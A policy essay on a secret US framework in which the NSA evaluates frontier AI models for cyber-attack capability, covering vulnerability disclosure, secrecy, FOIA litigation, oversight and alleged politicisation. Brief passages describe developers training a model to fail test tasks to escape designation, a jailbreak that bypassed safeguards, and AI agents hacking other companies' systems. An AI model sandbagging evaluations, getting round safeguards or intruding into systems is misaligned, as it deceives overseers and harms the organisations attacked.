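General Joshua Rudd runs both the NSA, which does defence and espionage, and US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in cyberspace. A model that is dangerous because it finds flaws quickly is useful to him for the same reason.

"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not say which companies were involved or whether any had shared an unreleased model. Earlier that month, *The New York Times* had reported that the NSA was trying out Mythos on the defences of American military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The agency also has less aggressive uses in mind, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants AI to help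 analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

Trump has told national security agencies to move faster on AI. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, the companion to the June order, calls for "deep, proactive partnerships" with AI companies and for security staff to get the most advanced models without delay. It also encourages the agencies to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, noted that the memorandum also tells them to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries. The NSA's AI centre may do this by running joint attack exercises with companies and helping to vet their staff. The centre's evaluators may therefore be judging companies that their colleagues are both helping and buying from.

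These interests could make the NSA strict rather than lenient. A high score can lead to 30 days of early access, so an agency that wants access to every model has a reason to set the threshold low. Developers would then face more reviews than the danger justified. The bigger worry is how the agency might use what it learns during a review, such as a flaw in widely used software. The White House has not published the framework's limits on such use.

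The arrangement has a reasonable defence. People who plan cyber operations are the best judges of whether a model would help with one. The NSA also has to protect American networks from the same models, so it has a reason to take the danger seriously. A civilian tester would have conflicts of interest too. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth, which could sometimes clash with safety. But the NSA has more reason than Commerce to keep a flaw secret, because it breaks into foreign networks and Commerce does not.

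### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Suppose the NSA is testing a model and the model finds a flaw in a popular router. The government can tell the manufacturer, which protects everyone who owns the router, or keep the flaw secret and use it to spy on foreign targets. The government has a procedure for this choice called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its charter in November 2017. "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests in the decision.

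An agency that finds a flaw that is not publicly known submits it to a secretariat and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies that have a stake, and they have a few days to agree or object. If the agencies cannot agree, a board decides. Its members come from the intelligence agencies, the military, and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security. An agency that disputes the result can appeal to the National Security Council. The board considers how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision within a year.

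This partly addresses the conflict of interest, because the NSA does not decide alone. But the agency runs the secretariat, and the process can't start until somebody submits the flaw. Under the charter, agreements with private partners may also restrict disclosure. If a developer shared its model under a confidentiality agreement, the terms could affect what the government may do with flaws the model found.

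The number of flaws is another difficulty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the process in fiscal 2023, but not how many it kept. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard alone listed about forty times as many valid bugs. Officials who can debate a few dozen flaws a year would need a way to sort thousands. An obvious shortcut is to disclose everything by default and debate only the exceptions.

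AI also strengthens the case for disclosure. A secret flaw is useful to the NSA only while others don't know about it, and several developers now have models with skills like those of Mythos. If one model can find a flaw in an afternoon, a foreign agency with a similar model may find it the next week. The NSA would also lose less by disclosing a flaw, since its own models could help it look for another. However, most of the bugs on Anthropic's dashboard were still unpatched, and each additional person who learns of an unpatched flaw could leak it.

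### Bringing secret knowledge into a civilian centre

Someone who wants CAISI to lead can accept that the NSA knows more about attackers without agreeing that it must run the tests. NSA staff could build a secret practice network based on real foreign operations, and CAISI's cleared staff could test the models on it. The details would stay classified, but CAISI could publish a general finding if the government allowed it.

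Much of the structure needed for this exists. CAISI convenes Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a group of experts from several agencies who can take part in CAISI's evaluations. The NSA was a member when the Commerce Department set up the group in November 2024. Kratsios has suggested bringing in talented people for temporary "tours of duty", which would suit intelligence officers as well as engineers from industry.

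The British institute already works roughly this way. It cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute still publishes its main results. But it has far more money than CAISI, so its example does not show that CAISI could do the same on $10 million a year.

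The NSA would also have to be willing to lend its best people and share what they know. Intelligence agencies guard their sources closely, even from each other, and CAISI cannot compel them to cooperate. Sending CAISI's AI researchers to the NSA instead might produce an equally good test, but the agency that wants to use the models would still be judging them.

A shared centre has a clearer advantage outside cybersecurity, because the NSA has no special expertise in other fields. The Energy Department's three nuclear weapons laboratories have secure buildings and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Horizon considers them a possible site for classified testing. CAISI could draw on the laboratories for some tests and the NSA for others.

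In June the administration moved in the other direction. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that the memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI, and that some officials complained that the executive order had given a new group work CAISI was already doing.

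## What secrecy does to public accountability

Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework, as Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) notes in a lawsuit over the scheme. But by early December the government had published neither the framework nor the names of any covered models or trusted partners. Keeping some of this information secret is easier to defend because it would be far more useful to an attacker than the rest.

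### What a secret scheme can hide

| Information | What disclosure could give away | What secrecy costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Practice material, and hints about which attack methods the government knows | Outside researchers cannot find mistakes in the test |
| Threshold | A level to stay just below, and a rough idea of what worries officials | Developers cannot plan, and nobody outside can tell whether the NSA treats similar models alike |
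| Result for a model | Which model is worth stealing, and what to use it for | Customers and infrastructure operators cannot judge the danger |
| Procedure | Little, apart from where and how companies store unreleased models | Companies don't know what they would be agreeing to, and the public cannot see what limits bind officials |
| List of trusted partners | A list of places from which to steal the model | Excluded firms cannot learn why, and nobody can check for favouritism |

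The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. If the NSA published one of its practice networks with instructions for breaking in, copies would spread online and end up in the text developers use to train their models. A model could then recall the solution instead of working it out, and its score would overstate its skill. A developer who wanted to avoid designation could instead train its model to fail those particular tasks while leaving it able to carry out similar attacks elsewhere. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run cleanly only during it.

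Publishing a realistic test could also tell foreign hackers which of their methods the NSA has discovered.

The threshold is less sensitive, because it reveals little to someone who has not seen the test. Officials could describe it in words, such as "can take over a defended company network without human help". Developers might then stop just short of it, but that is the intended result if their models really lack the skill. Secrecy also hides the threshold less well from the companies being tested than from outsiders, such as university researchers and small firms that have never submitted a model. A developer that submits several versions of a model and learns which ones are covered can work out roughly where the threshold is.

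Test results can help attackers even if the test stays secret. If the NSA announced that a model could take over a particular brand of water pump controller, criminals would know which model to use and what to attack, and water companies might need months to install a fix. This is a good reason to leave out details or delay publication, but a weaker reason for permanent silence. The UK's AI Security Institute published how often Claude Mythos Preview got through its practice networks, but did not explain each step of the attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company published a 37-page technical report on August 26, and independent evaluators published their own analysis the same day.

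The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety testing, where the government crashes cars and shares the data with the public. The comparison fits AI test results better than test items, because a description of a crash test does not help anyone attack a car.

Semafor's *View* partly defends the administration, arguing that the scheme mainly gives the government a head start on what is coming. That could be valuable for cyber attack and defence, so officials would want to keep it private. This is a reason to protect what the NSA learns from a model, but it has little bearing on the rules for how long officials keep the model or who may use it.

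*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article in Homeland Security Newswire, accepts that officials should hide anything that could help with an attack, but finds no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. It adds that secrecy invites suspicion of cronyism when the government clears a model and of political motives when it objects to one, and officials who acted properly would have no easy way to prove it.

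Whether to publish the list of partners is a harder question. Organisations with early access to a dangerous model are attractive targets, and thieves could use the list to find the one with the weakest security. Publishing only the number of partners in each industry would avoid that problem, but a rejected security firm still couldn't find out whether its competitor was given access.

### The attempt to obtain the framework

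Axios noted in August that the White House's decision not to publish the framework left American allies guessing, as well as companies and researchers. CBS News found that it was still unpublished on September 10. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right had asked for its release by then.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates against what it sees as threats to American democracy, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act. On August 7 it sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export control bureau. It asked for the scheme's rules, participants and legal basis, but not for the benchmark or the threshold. The cyber director's office replied that limited resources would keep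 it from answering within 20 days, and Protect Democracy then sued on September 1.

In mid-September, the science office released the first documents, 132 pages so heavily redacted that Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused in October despite an agreement between the two sides.

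The cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused the request in a letter dated October 30. It withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. With the letter, it sent a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld document and the reason for withholding it so that a judge can assess the claims. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, according to *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an account of the letter by the small news site Bot Mutiny.

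Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, all but one by email, naming trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. They date from June 25 to September 17, so officials began clearing partners about five weeks before they finished the framework. This fits Protect Democracy's account that in late June, before Commerce lifted its export controls on Anthropic, the company could restore access to Mythos 5 only for partners that government agencies had designated. The index's phrase "covered model" suggests that officials have treated at least one model as covered, but it does not prove that the NSA's director made a formal determination, since officials wrote the index months after the first messages.

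The index also suggests how partners are chosen, which the order does not specify. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Companies therefore seem to propose their own customers, and officials decide which to clear.

### How strong the government's reasons are

The Freedom of Information Act applies to the Office of the National Cyber Director (2026), which proposed its own rules for handling requests in March. The government relied on four of the act's nine exemptions in its October letter.

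Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. The government claims it for the framework, even though the official who explained in August why the White House would not publish the document treated it as unclassified. Agencies can classify a document after someone has requested it, but President Obama's 2009 order on classification, Executive Order 13526, requires them to do so document by document under the direction of a senior official. It also forbids them to classify anything to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security, yet officials had gone through the framework with company staff on August 4. If anyone there lacked a security clearance, the claim will be hard to defend.

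Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. Here the government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government. Rules written by officials do not seem to be that kind of information.

Exemption 5 protects several kinds of internal communication, including the drafts and advice that come before a decision, known as the deliberative process. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the deliberative process protection does not extend to a final policy that an agency applies. It should not cover the framework if the framework was as complete in August as the White House claimed.

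The government also invokes the presidential communications privilege, which protects confidential advice to the president. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* explains that courts treat this privilege as harder to overcome than the others. In another case this autumn over a legal memo on military strikes against boats, a judge rejected the deliberative and attorney-client claims but was still considering the presidential one. The privilege could well protect the other document for which the government claims Exemption 5, a May 24 draft of the executive order that includes discussion with government lawyers about legal authority. The privilege suits the framework less well because officials wrote the framework for companies to follow.

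The government relies partly on Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, to withhold the partner lists. This is probably its best argument, since companies commonly keep their customers' names private. No court had publicly ruled on any of these claims by early December.

Hickok wrote in June that nobody would be able to get the benchmarking criteria or results through freedom of information requests. This overstates the law, because the order cannot repeal the Freedom of Information Act and judges can inspect withheld documents themselves. But the prediction has held up well so far, since the lawsuit has produced a title, some dates and a count of emails but none of the rules.

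### Extra protection for the NSA's records

Protect Democracy did not send a request to the NSA, which would probably have released even less. Under Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, no law requires the agency to disclose its functions or any information about its activities. Courts read this broadly, and the NSA can use it under Exemption 3 to withhold unclassified records without showing that their release would do harm.

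The NSA has already used its secrecy powers to avoid disclosing any dealings with a technology company. In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had broken into its systems, and the press reported that the company had turned to the NSA for help. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, asked for records of the relationship. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that it had any, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2012. The agency could presumably give the same answer if asked whether it had tested a particular AI model.

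NIST and CAISI have no such statute. They could still withhold classified material, trade secrets and drafts, but only if each document fell under one of the ordinary exemptions. Putting a civilian agency in charge would therefore make some difference to public access, even if neither Congress nor the president required publication.

### What courts could review

Of the usual outside checks, Executive Order 14409 appears to mention only the courts, in the clause that disclaims enforceable rights. That clause does not rule out lawsuits under the Administrative Procedure Act. But courts normally review only final actions with legal consequences, and a designation under the order has none because the developer may ignore it.

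A company could argue that it had no real choice, as a law firm's note on Mondaq suggests, but a judge would want evidence of pressure, such as an official's threat to cancel a contract. By contrast, Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Development Act would make NSA review mandatory, with penalties, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). A company facing a penalty could show a court a much clearer injury than one that had volunteered.

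An organisation that officials refused to clear as a trusted partner may have a better case than the developer. For example, a security firm could lose customers to a rival that had received a powerful model months earlier. But the firm would need to show that the government excluded it, and those decisions are recorded in emails that the government is withholding. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the plaintiffs challenged a surveillance law, but the programme's secrecy kept them from getting evidence that the government was intercepting their communications or was certain to do so. The Supreme Court dismissed the challenge because they could not show either.

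Courts have even less say over the power the government used against Anthropic in June. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company can still bring constitutional claims, but it cannot make the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily.

Hickok is right that the NSA's decisions will be hard to contest, but secrecy is only part of the reason. Even if the NSA published its whole benchmark, a developer that disagreed with its designation would struggle to get a judge to hear the case. Biometric Update also notes that the order gives developers no way to challenge a designation within the government.

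### Auditors and congressional committees

Some people outside the president's control have a legal right to see classified information. Under the National Security Act, intelligence agencies must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. The order does not need to repeat this duty. But testing an American company's product is not obviously an intelligence activity, so the NSA might argue that the duty does not apply. The armed services committees could still ask about the testing, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department.

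The committees usually hear such evidence in closed sessions and cannot freely repeat it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not say what he meant. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. Wyden could do little with what he knew while most of his colleagues were content with the programme.

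Hickok is right that the order does not require unclassified summaries for Congress. The agencies have a general duty to inform the intelligence committees, but they can meet it with classified briefings. It is unclear how much Congress has learned about the framework. Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules, but an outside group might not know about closed briefings.

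Some members of Congress have asked about the lack of published findings from the civilian testers. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote a letter raising reports that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Congress first asked questions in August, according to the Associated Press, and three months later the centre was still not publishing. A committee that gets no answer can issue a subpoena if its majority agrees, which may become more likely when Democrats take power in Congress in January.

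The NSA, the Defense Department, Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce each have an inspector general, an internal auditor who can read classified files, interview staff and report to Congress. Inspectors general often publish their findings with the secret parts removed. One could check, for instance, whether the NSA had applied the same threshold to two rival models. But the president can remove them. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. The defence, Treasury and homeland security secretaries can also block some audits on national security grounds, though Congress must then receive their reasons.

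The Government Accountability Office works for Congress, so the president cannot dismiss its auditors. Hickok is right that the text of the order gives the office no role, but Congress has given it the power to examine federal programmes and a right to the records it needs. However, the office cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests. It would have less difficulty examining the Treasury's part of the scheme or the cyber director's choice of partners.

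These audits are slow. The Government Accountability Office usually starts one when a committee asks for it, and a full audit can easily take a year. Protect Democracy argues that information about the scheme becomes outdated within weeks, because companies keep releasing new models. By the time an audit found that the NSA had misjudged a model, the model might be obsolete or have spread to millions of users.

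### What an unclassified summary could contain

The government could publish a lot without exposing the test. Suppose a fictional company, Heron Labs, submitted a model called Heron 3. After the review, the NSA might publish this:

> The version of Heron 3 submitted on March 2 is classed as a covered frontier model because, with its safeguards off and no human help, it repeatedly took control of practice networks with defences like those of a medium-sized company. No model on public sale has done this reliably in the same tests. Confidence in the assessment is high for office networks but low for industrial equipment, where testers ran few trials. Officials had access to the model for 24 days and reported 11 software flaws to the manufacturers. Early access covers 40 organisations, with 15 in energy, 14 in banking and 11 in health care.

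An attacker would learn from the summary that Heron 3 is good at breaking into networks, which the company would probably advertise anyway. The summary does not reveal the tasks, the pass mark, the flaws or the partners' names. Its most sensitive part before release is the model's status, because foreign spies could use it to identify which company to steal from. The NSA could therefore delay publishing until the model went on general sale, or publish after a fixed period if it never did. The NSA might also need to remove the remark about industrial equipment, since it shows where the government's testing is limited.

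The summary would be useful even to people who could not see the evidence behind it. A power company would know to patch its office network quickly and not to assume that its turbines were safe. If the NSA later gave nearly the same reasons but found another model not covered, reporters and rival developers could ask why. Outside laboratories could also test Heron 3 once it was on sale, though the safeguards in the public version might hide some of its abilities. If they got past the safeguards and the model still could not break into a small office network, they would have reason to question the NSA's finding.

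A summary can also mislead, and outsiders would find it hard to tell if an agency had left out an awkward result. Someone with a clearance who does not work for the NSA's director would have to compare the summary with the classified file. The NSA's inspector general already has the legal power to do that.

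## Whether oversight is used for political ends

An official who wanted to punish an AI company would rarely admit it, and classified reasons would make the motive harder to prove. Juan Londoño warned that officials could use the choice of trusted partners as a weapon, but this is hard to check because the government has withheld the lists of partners. In 2026 the administration also made several better-documented decisions about AI companies and the people who test their models, most of which involved Anthropic.

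### A test for politicisation

Politicisation means using oversight powers, appointments or access to reward or punish people for political reasons instead of acting on a model's measured risk. It has three main signs. Officials may treat like cases differently, for instance by holding back one company's model while letting a rival sell one with the same abilities. They may act for reasons unrelated to measured risk, such as criticism of the president by a company's chief executive. Or they may skip the procedure they said they would follow.

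Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Two models with the same test score may differ in how well their developers guard them. Officials may leave their best reason out of a public statement because it is classified, and in an emergency they may have to act before a committee can meet. The case for politicisation is much stronger when several signs occur together, or when documents show why officials acted.

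Political influence on policy does not by itself show that oversight is being used for political ends. Voters choose presidents partly for how much they will regulate, and a bad rule that applies equally to every developer does not favor or punish particular developers.

### The cancelled signing

On May 20 the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the AI order the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the country's lead over China.

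*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a commentary on the legal website Lawfare, cites an official who said that David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed" the order. Tech Policy Press describes an overnight pressure campaign that also included Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. It reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", but Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute that remark to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision.

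Lawfare reportedly now lists one of the article's two authors as an Anthropic employee, although the biographies published with it in May do not mention the company. Anthropic had been invited to the ceremony and has long supported regulation, so the article's criticism of the cancellation may be biased. Trump himself confirmed the postponement, so the basic facts do not depend on the article.

Trump signed a nearly identical order twelve days later, with the maximum review cut from 90 days to 30. The shorter period applies to every developer, so it does not single anyone out. The government has not published evidence that either period is long enough to test a model. The clearest sign of a problem is that a call from a former official overturned an order that staff had finished.

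Musk and Zuckerberg also run companies that the order would affect, and they had better access to the president than most people who disagreed with them. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory, but he did not. This is good evidence that a few well-connected businessmen influenced the policy, but not that Trump used the order to reward or punish a company.

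### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The supply chain designation began with a contract negotiation. The Pentagon wanted to offer Claude on its GenAI.mil platform for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in late February that if the company kept those exceptions, he would either invoke the Defense Production Act, on the grounds that Anthropic was essential to national security, or designate the company a supply chain risk.

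On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the company was too dangerous to use as a supplier.

The government argued that a private company should not decide how the military uses its tools, and that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing authorised tasks. Critics saw a political motive. Valerie Wirtschafter said on a Brookings podcast that the dispute was "obviously about the politics of AI" and about how the White House perceived Anthropic.

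Hegseth had used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the designation under the first statute was "illegal and baseless". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she also called it "unlawful retaliation". Anthropic won four of its five claims.

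Lin relied partly on the Pentagon's own records. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the department wrote in an internal memorandum that it had raised Anthropic's risk level because of the company's dealings with the press. Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake if the department had given it notice.

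The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. In the majority's view, the statute is about "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and the first President Bush nominated the dissenter, Karen Henderson.

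The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Many software suppliers could do the same with their products, so the ruling gives the Pentagon broad discretion to designate suppliers as risks. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, even though it said it had "no quarrel" with the California case's conclusions.

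On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request, and a Trump-aligned think tank opposed it. On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

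The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it probably would. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but other federal agencies can use Anthropic's products under this ruling.

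The designation shows all three signs of politicisation. The Pentagon gave Anthropic, an American company, a label historically reserved for foreign adversaries. It cited the company's dealings with the press in its memorandum and did not give the company a chance to respond first. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could reasonably have chosen another supplier without requiring every military contractor to cut commercial ties with the company, as Hegseth demanded in February.

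Hegseth's decision was about buying software, so it is only indirect evidence of how the NSA would judge models. But he has authority over the NSA's director, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes him as openly disdainful of Anthropic. Nobody has reported that he has interfered with a determination on a covered model.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI. He reportedly lasted four days. A department official said Commerce had "decided to move in a different direction", according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. The article reports that Commerce chose Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first administration, while Burns was still being onboarded.

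According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* reported instead that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, since Commerce may have chosen Fall because the White House objected to Burns.

It is reasonable to worry about a former employee of an AI company running the centre that tests its models. He might still own shares or judge his former colleagues' work too kindly. But his time at OpenAI, which the White House reportedly did not mention, would raise the same concern. Officials could also have asked him to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about his old employers. They must have known about his career when they hired him, since he had worked at two of the best-known companies in the field.

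Politics is a plausible explanation because the administration was already in court with Anthropic. But the claim about the White House's motive comes from one newspaper, and no internal document has confirmed it. Commerce was free to choose another director, so there is no sign that it broke a rule.

Fall resigned in July after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason. A resignation by itself is not evidence of political pressure.

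### Access to Mythos

On April 30 the White House reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving Claude Mythos to more organisations. The evidence is thin, and it is unclear whether officials forbade the expansion or only objected to it. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), published the next day, described Washington as "shaping policy around who gets access" to the most advanced systems because of concern about what the technology could do.

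*How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a later *Washington Post* report carried by The Spokesman-Review, says that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, probably in May, and they approved it. The company then disclosed that roughly 50 others already had access. Officials said that Anthropic took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld a partner's name and said it had quickly revoked the Korean firm's access.

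If the officials' account is right, they had a security reason to control the list. A company that loses track of who has a powerful hacking tool, or is slow to report it, increases the risk that criminals or foreign spies will get it.

OpenAI faced similar limits. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to thorough safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration than Anthropic was, which suggests that officials worried about capable models in general.

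Officials had no stated procedure to follow when they chose recipients in April, so they had a great deal of discretion. No one, including the companies they excluded, could check how they used it.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government order caused the suspension in June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5. The order barred foreign users, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) explains that the company shut out Americans as well because it could not check nationalities in real time.

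On June 26 the Commerce Department let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, defended the letter before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026).

#### The legal authority

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, and a statutory power to put interim controls on emerging technology. But the ban covered nearly all foreign nationals, so it would also have applied to people with no connection to military intelligence, such as an accountant in Canada. The letter did not explain what military intelligence work the models made possible.

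Commerce also had to treat use of a chatbot as an export. Under its rules, a company "exports" technology when it releases the technology to a foreigner, even inside the United States. But Fable 5's users see its answers, not its weights or source code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers to huge numbers of questions.

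The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain", but Rozenshtein (*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026) considers it plausible. No court appears to have ruled on the question, although one user of the model sued on June 23. A poor legal fit is weak evidence of a political motive, since officials in a hurry often use whatever power is most readily available.

#### The grounds

The letter gave no details of the security concern, but officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the problem with the White House on June 11. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback, according to a person familiar with its discussions. Senior officials then spent a day trying to persuade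 Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, known flaws. It also said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak (Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). If that is right, Commerce held Anthropic to a stricter standard than its competitor. But officials may have worried that other jailbreaks would unlock more of Fable's abilities, and one demonstration cannot show whether they would.

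Officials also had reasons unrelated to the jailbreak. They told *The Washington Post* that they no longer trusted Anthropic after the dispute over the Mythos list. One claimed that Anthropic had not complied with the voluntary testing scheme in the June order, although agencies still had until August to design it. "They dug their own grave," the official said. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*, which disclosed the connection.

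Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. No such assessment appears to be public. He also said that Commerce had not sent the letter through interagency review and that the rules did not require it for this kind of letter.

It is therefore clear who suspended the models and which legal powers the letter cited, but not how much the measured risk influenced the decision. Critics saw a licensing regime in practice, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's statement when he lifted the controls gives this view some support. He said that his department had worked to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according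 to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The government's behaviour later in the summer makes it less likely that the June order was part of a campaign against Anthropic. In July Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked into other companies' systems, which was worse than a jailbreak demonstration and would have been a better excuse for another order. No order is known to have followed, and OpenAI did not receive one after the attack on Hugging Face. The better explanation for the June order may be that officials distrusted Anthropic, had no agreed procedure, and used the strongest power available when the company refused to withdraw its model.

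Kessler also told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. A company could quote him in court to argue that the voluntary scheme was not really voluntary. Because officials can threaten any company that stays out of the scheme, they can also choose which ones to threaten.

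### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. The two jobs overlap because the commission enforces the consumer protection law that Clayton wants to use against careless developers.

But Ferguson now helps run a body that reports to the president and deals with companies his agency may sue. He could go easy on a company that had pleased Trump, or press harder on one that had not. Even if he did neither, a company might agree to something the Force wanted in the hope of a better settlement.

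So far there is no public evidence that oversight is being used for political ends. The FTC began its investigation before Trump announced the Force and is looking at more than one company, which counts against the idea that Ferguson opened it to punish a particular critic. FTC investigations are mostly confidential, so evidence of unequal treatment might appear only if the commission settled with one company and sued another for similar conduct.

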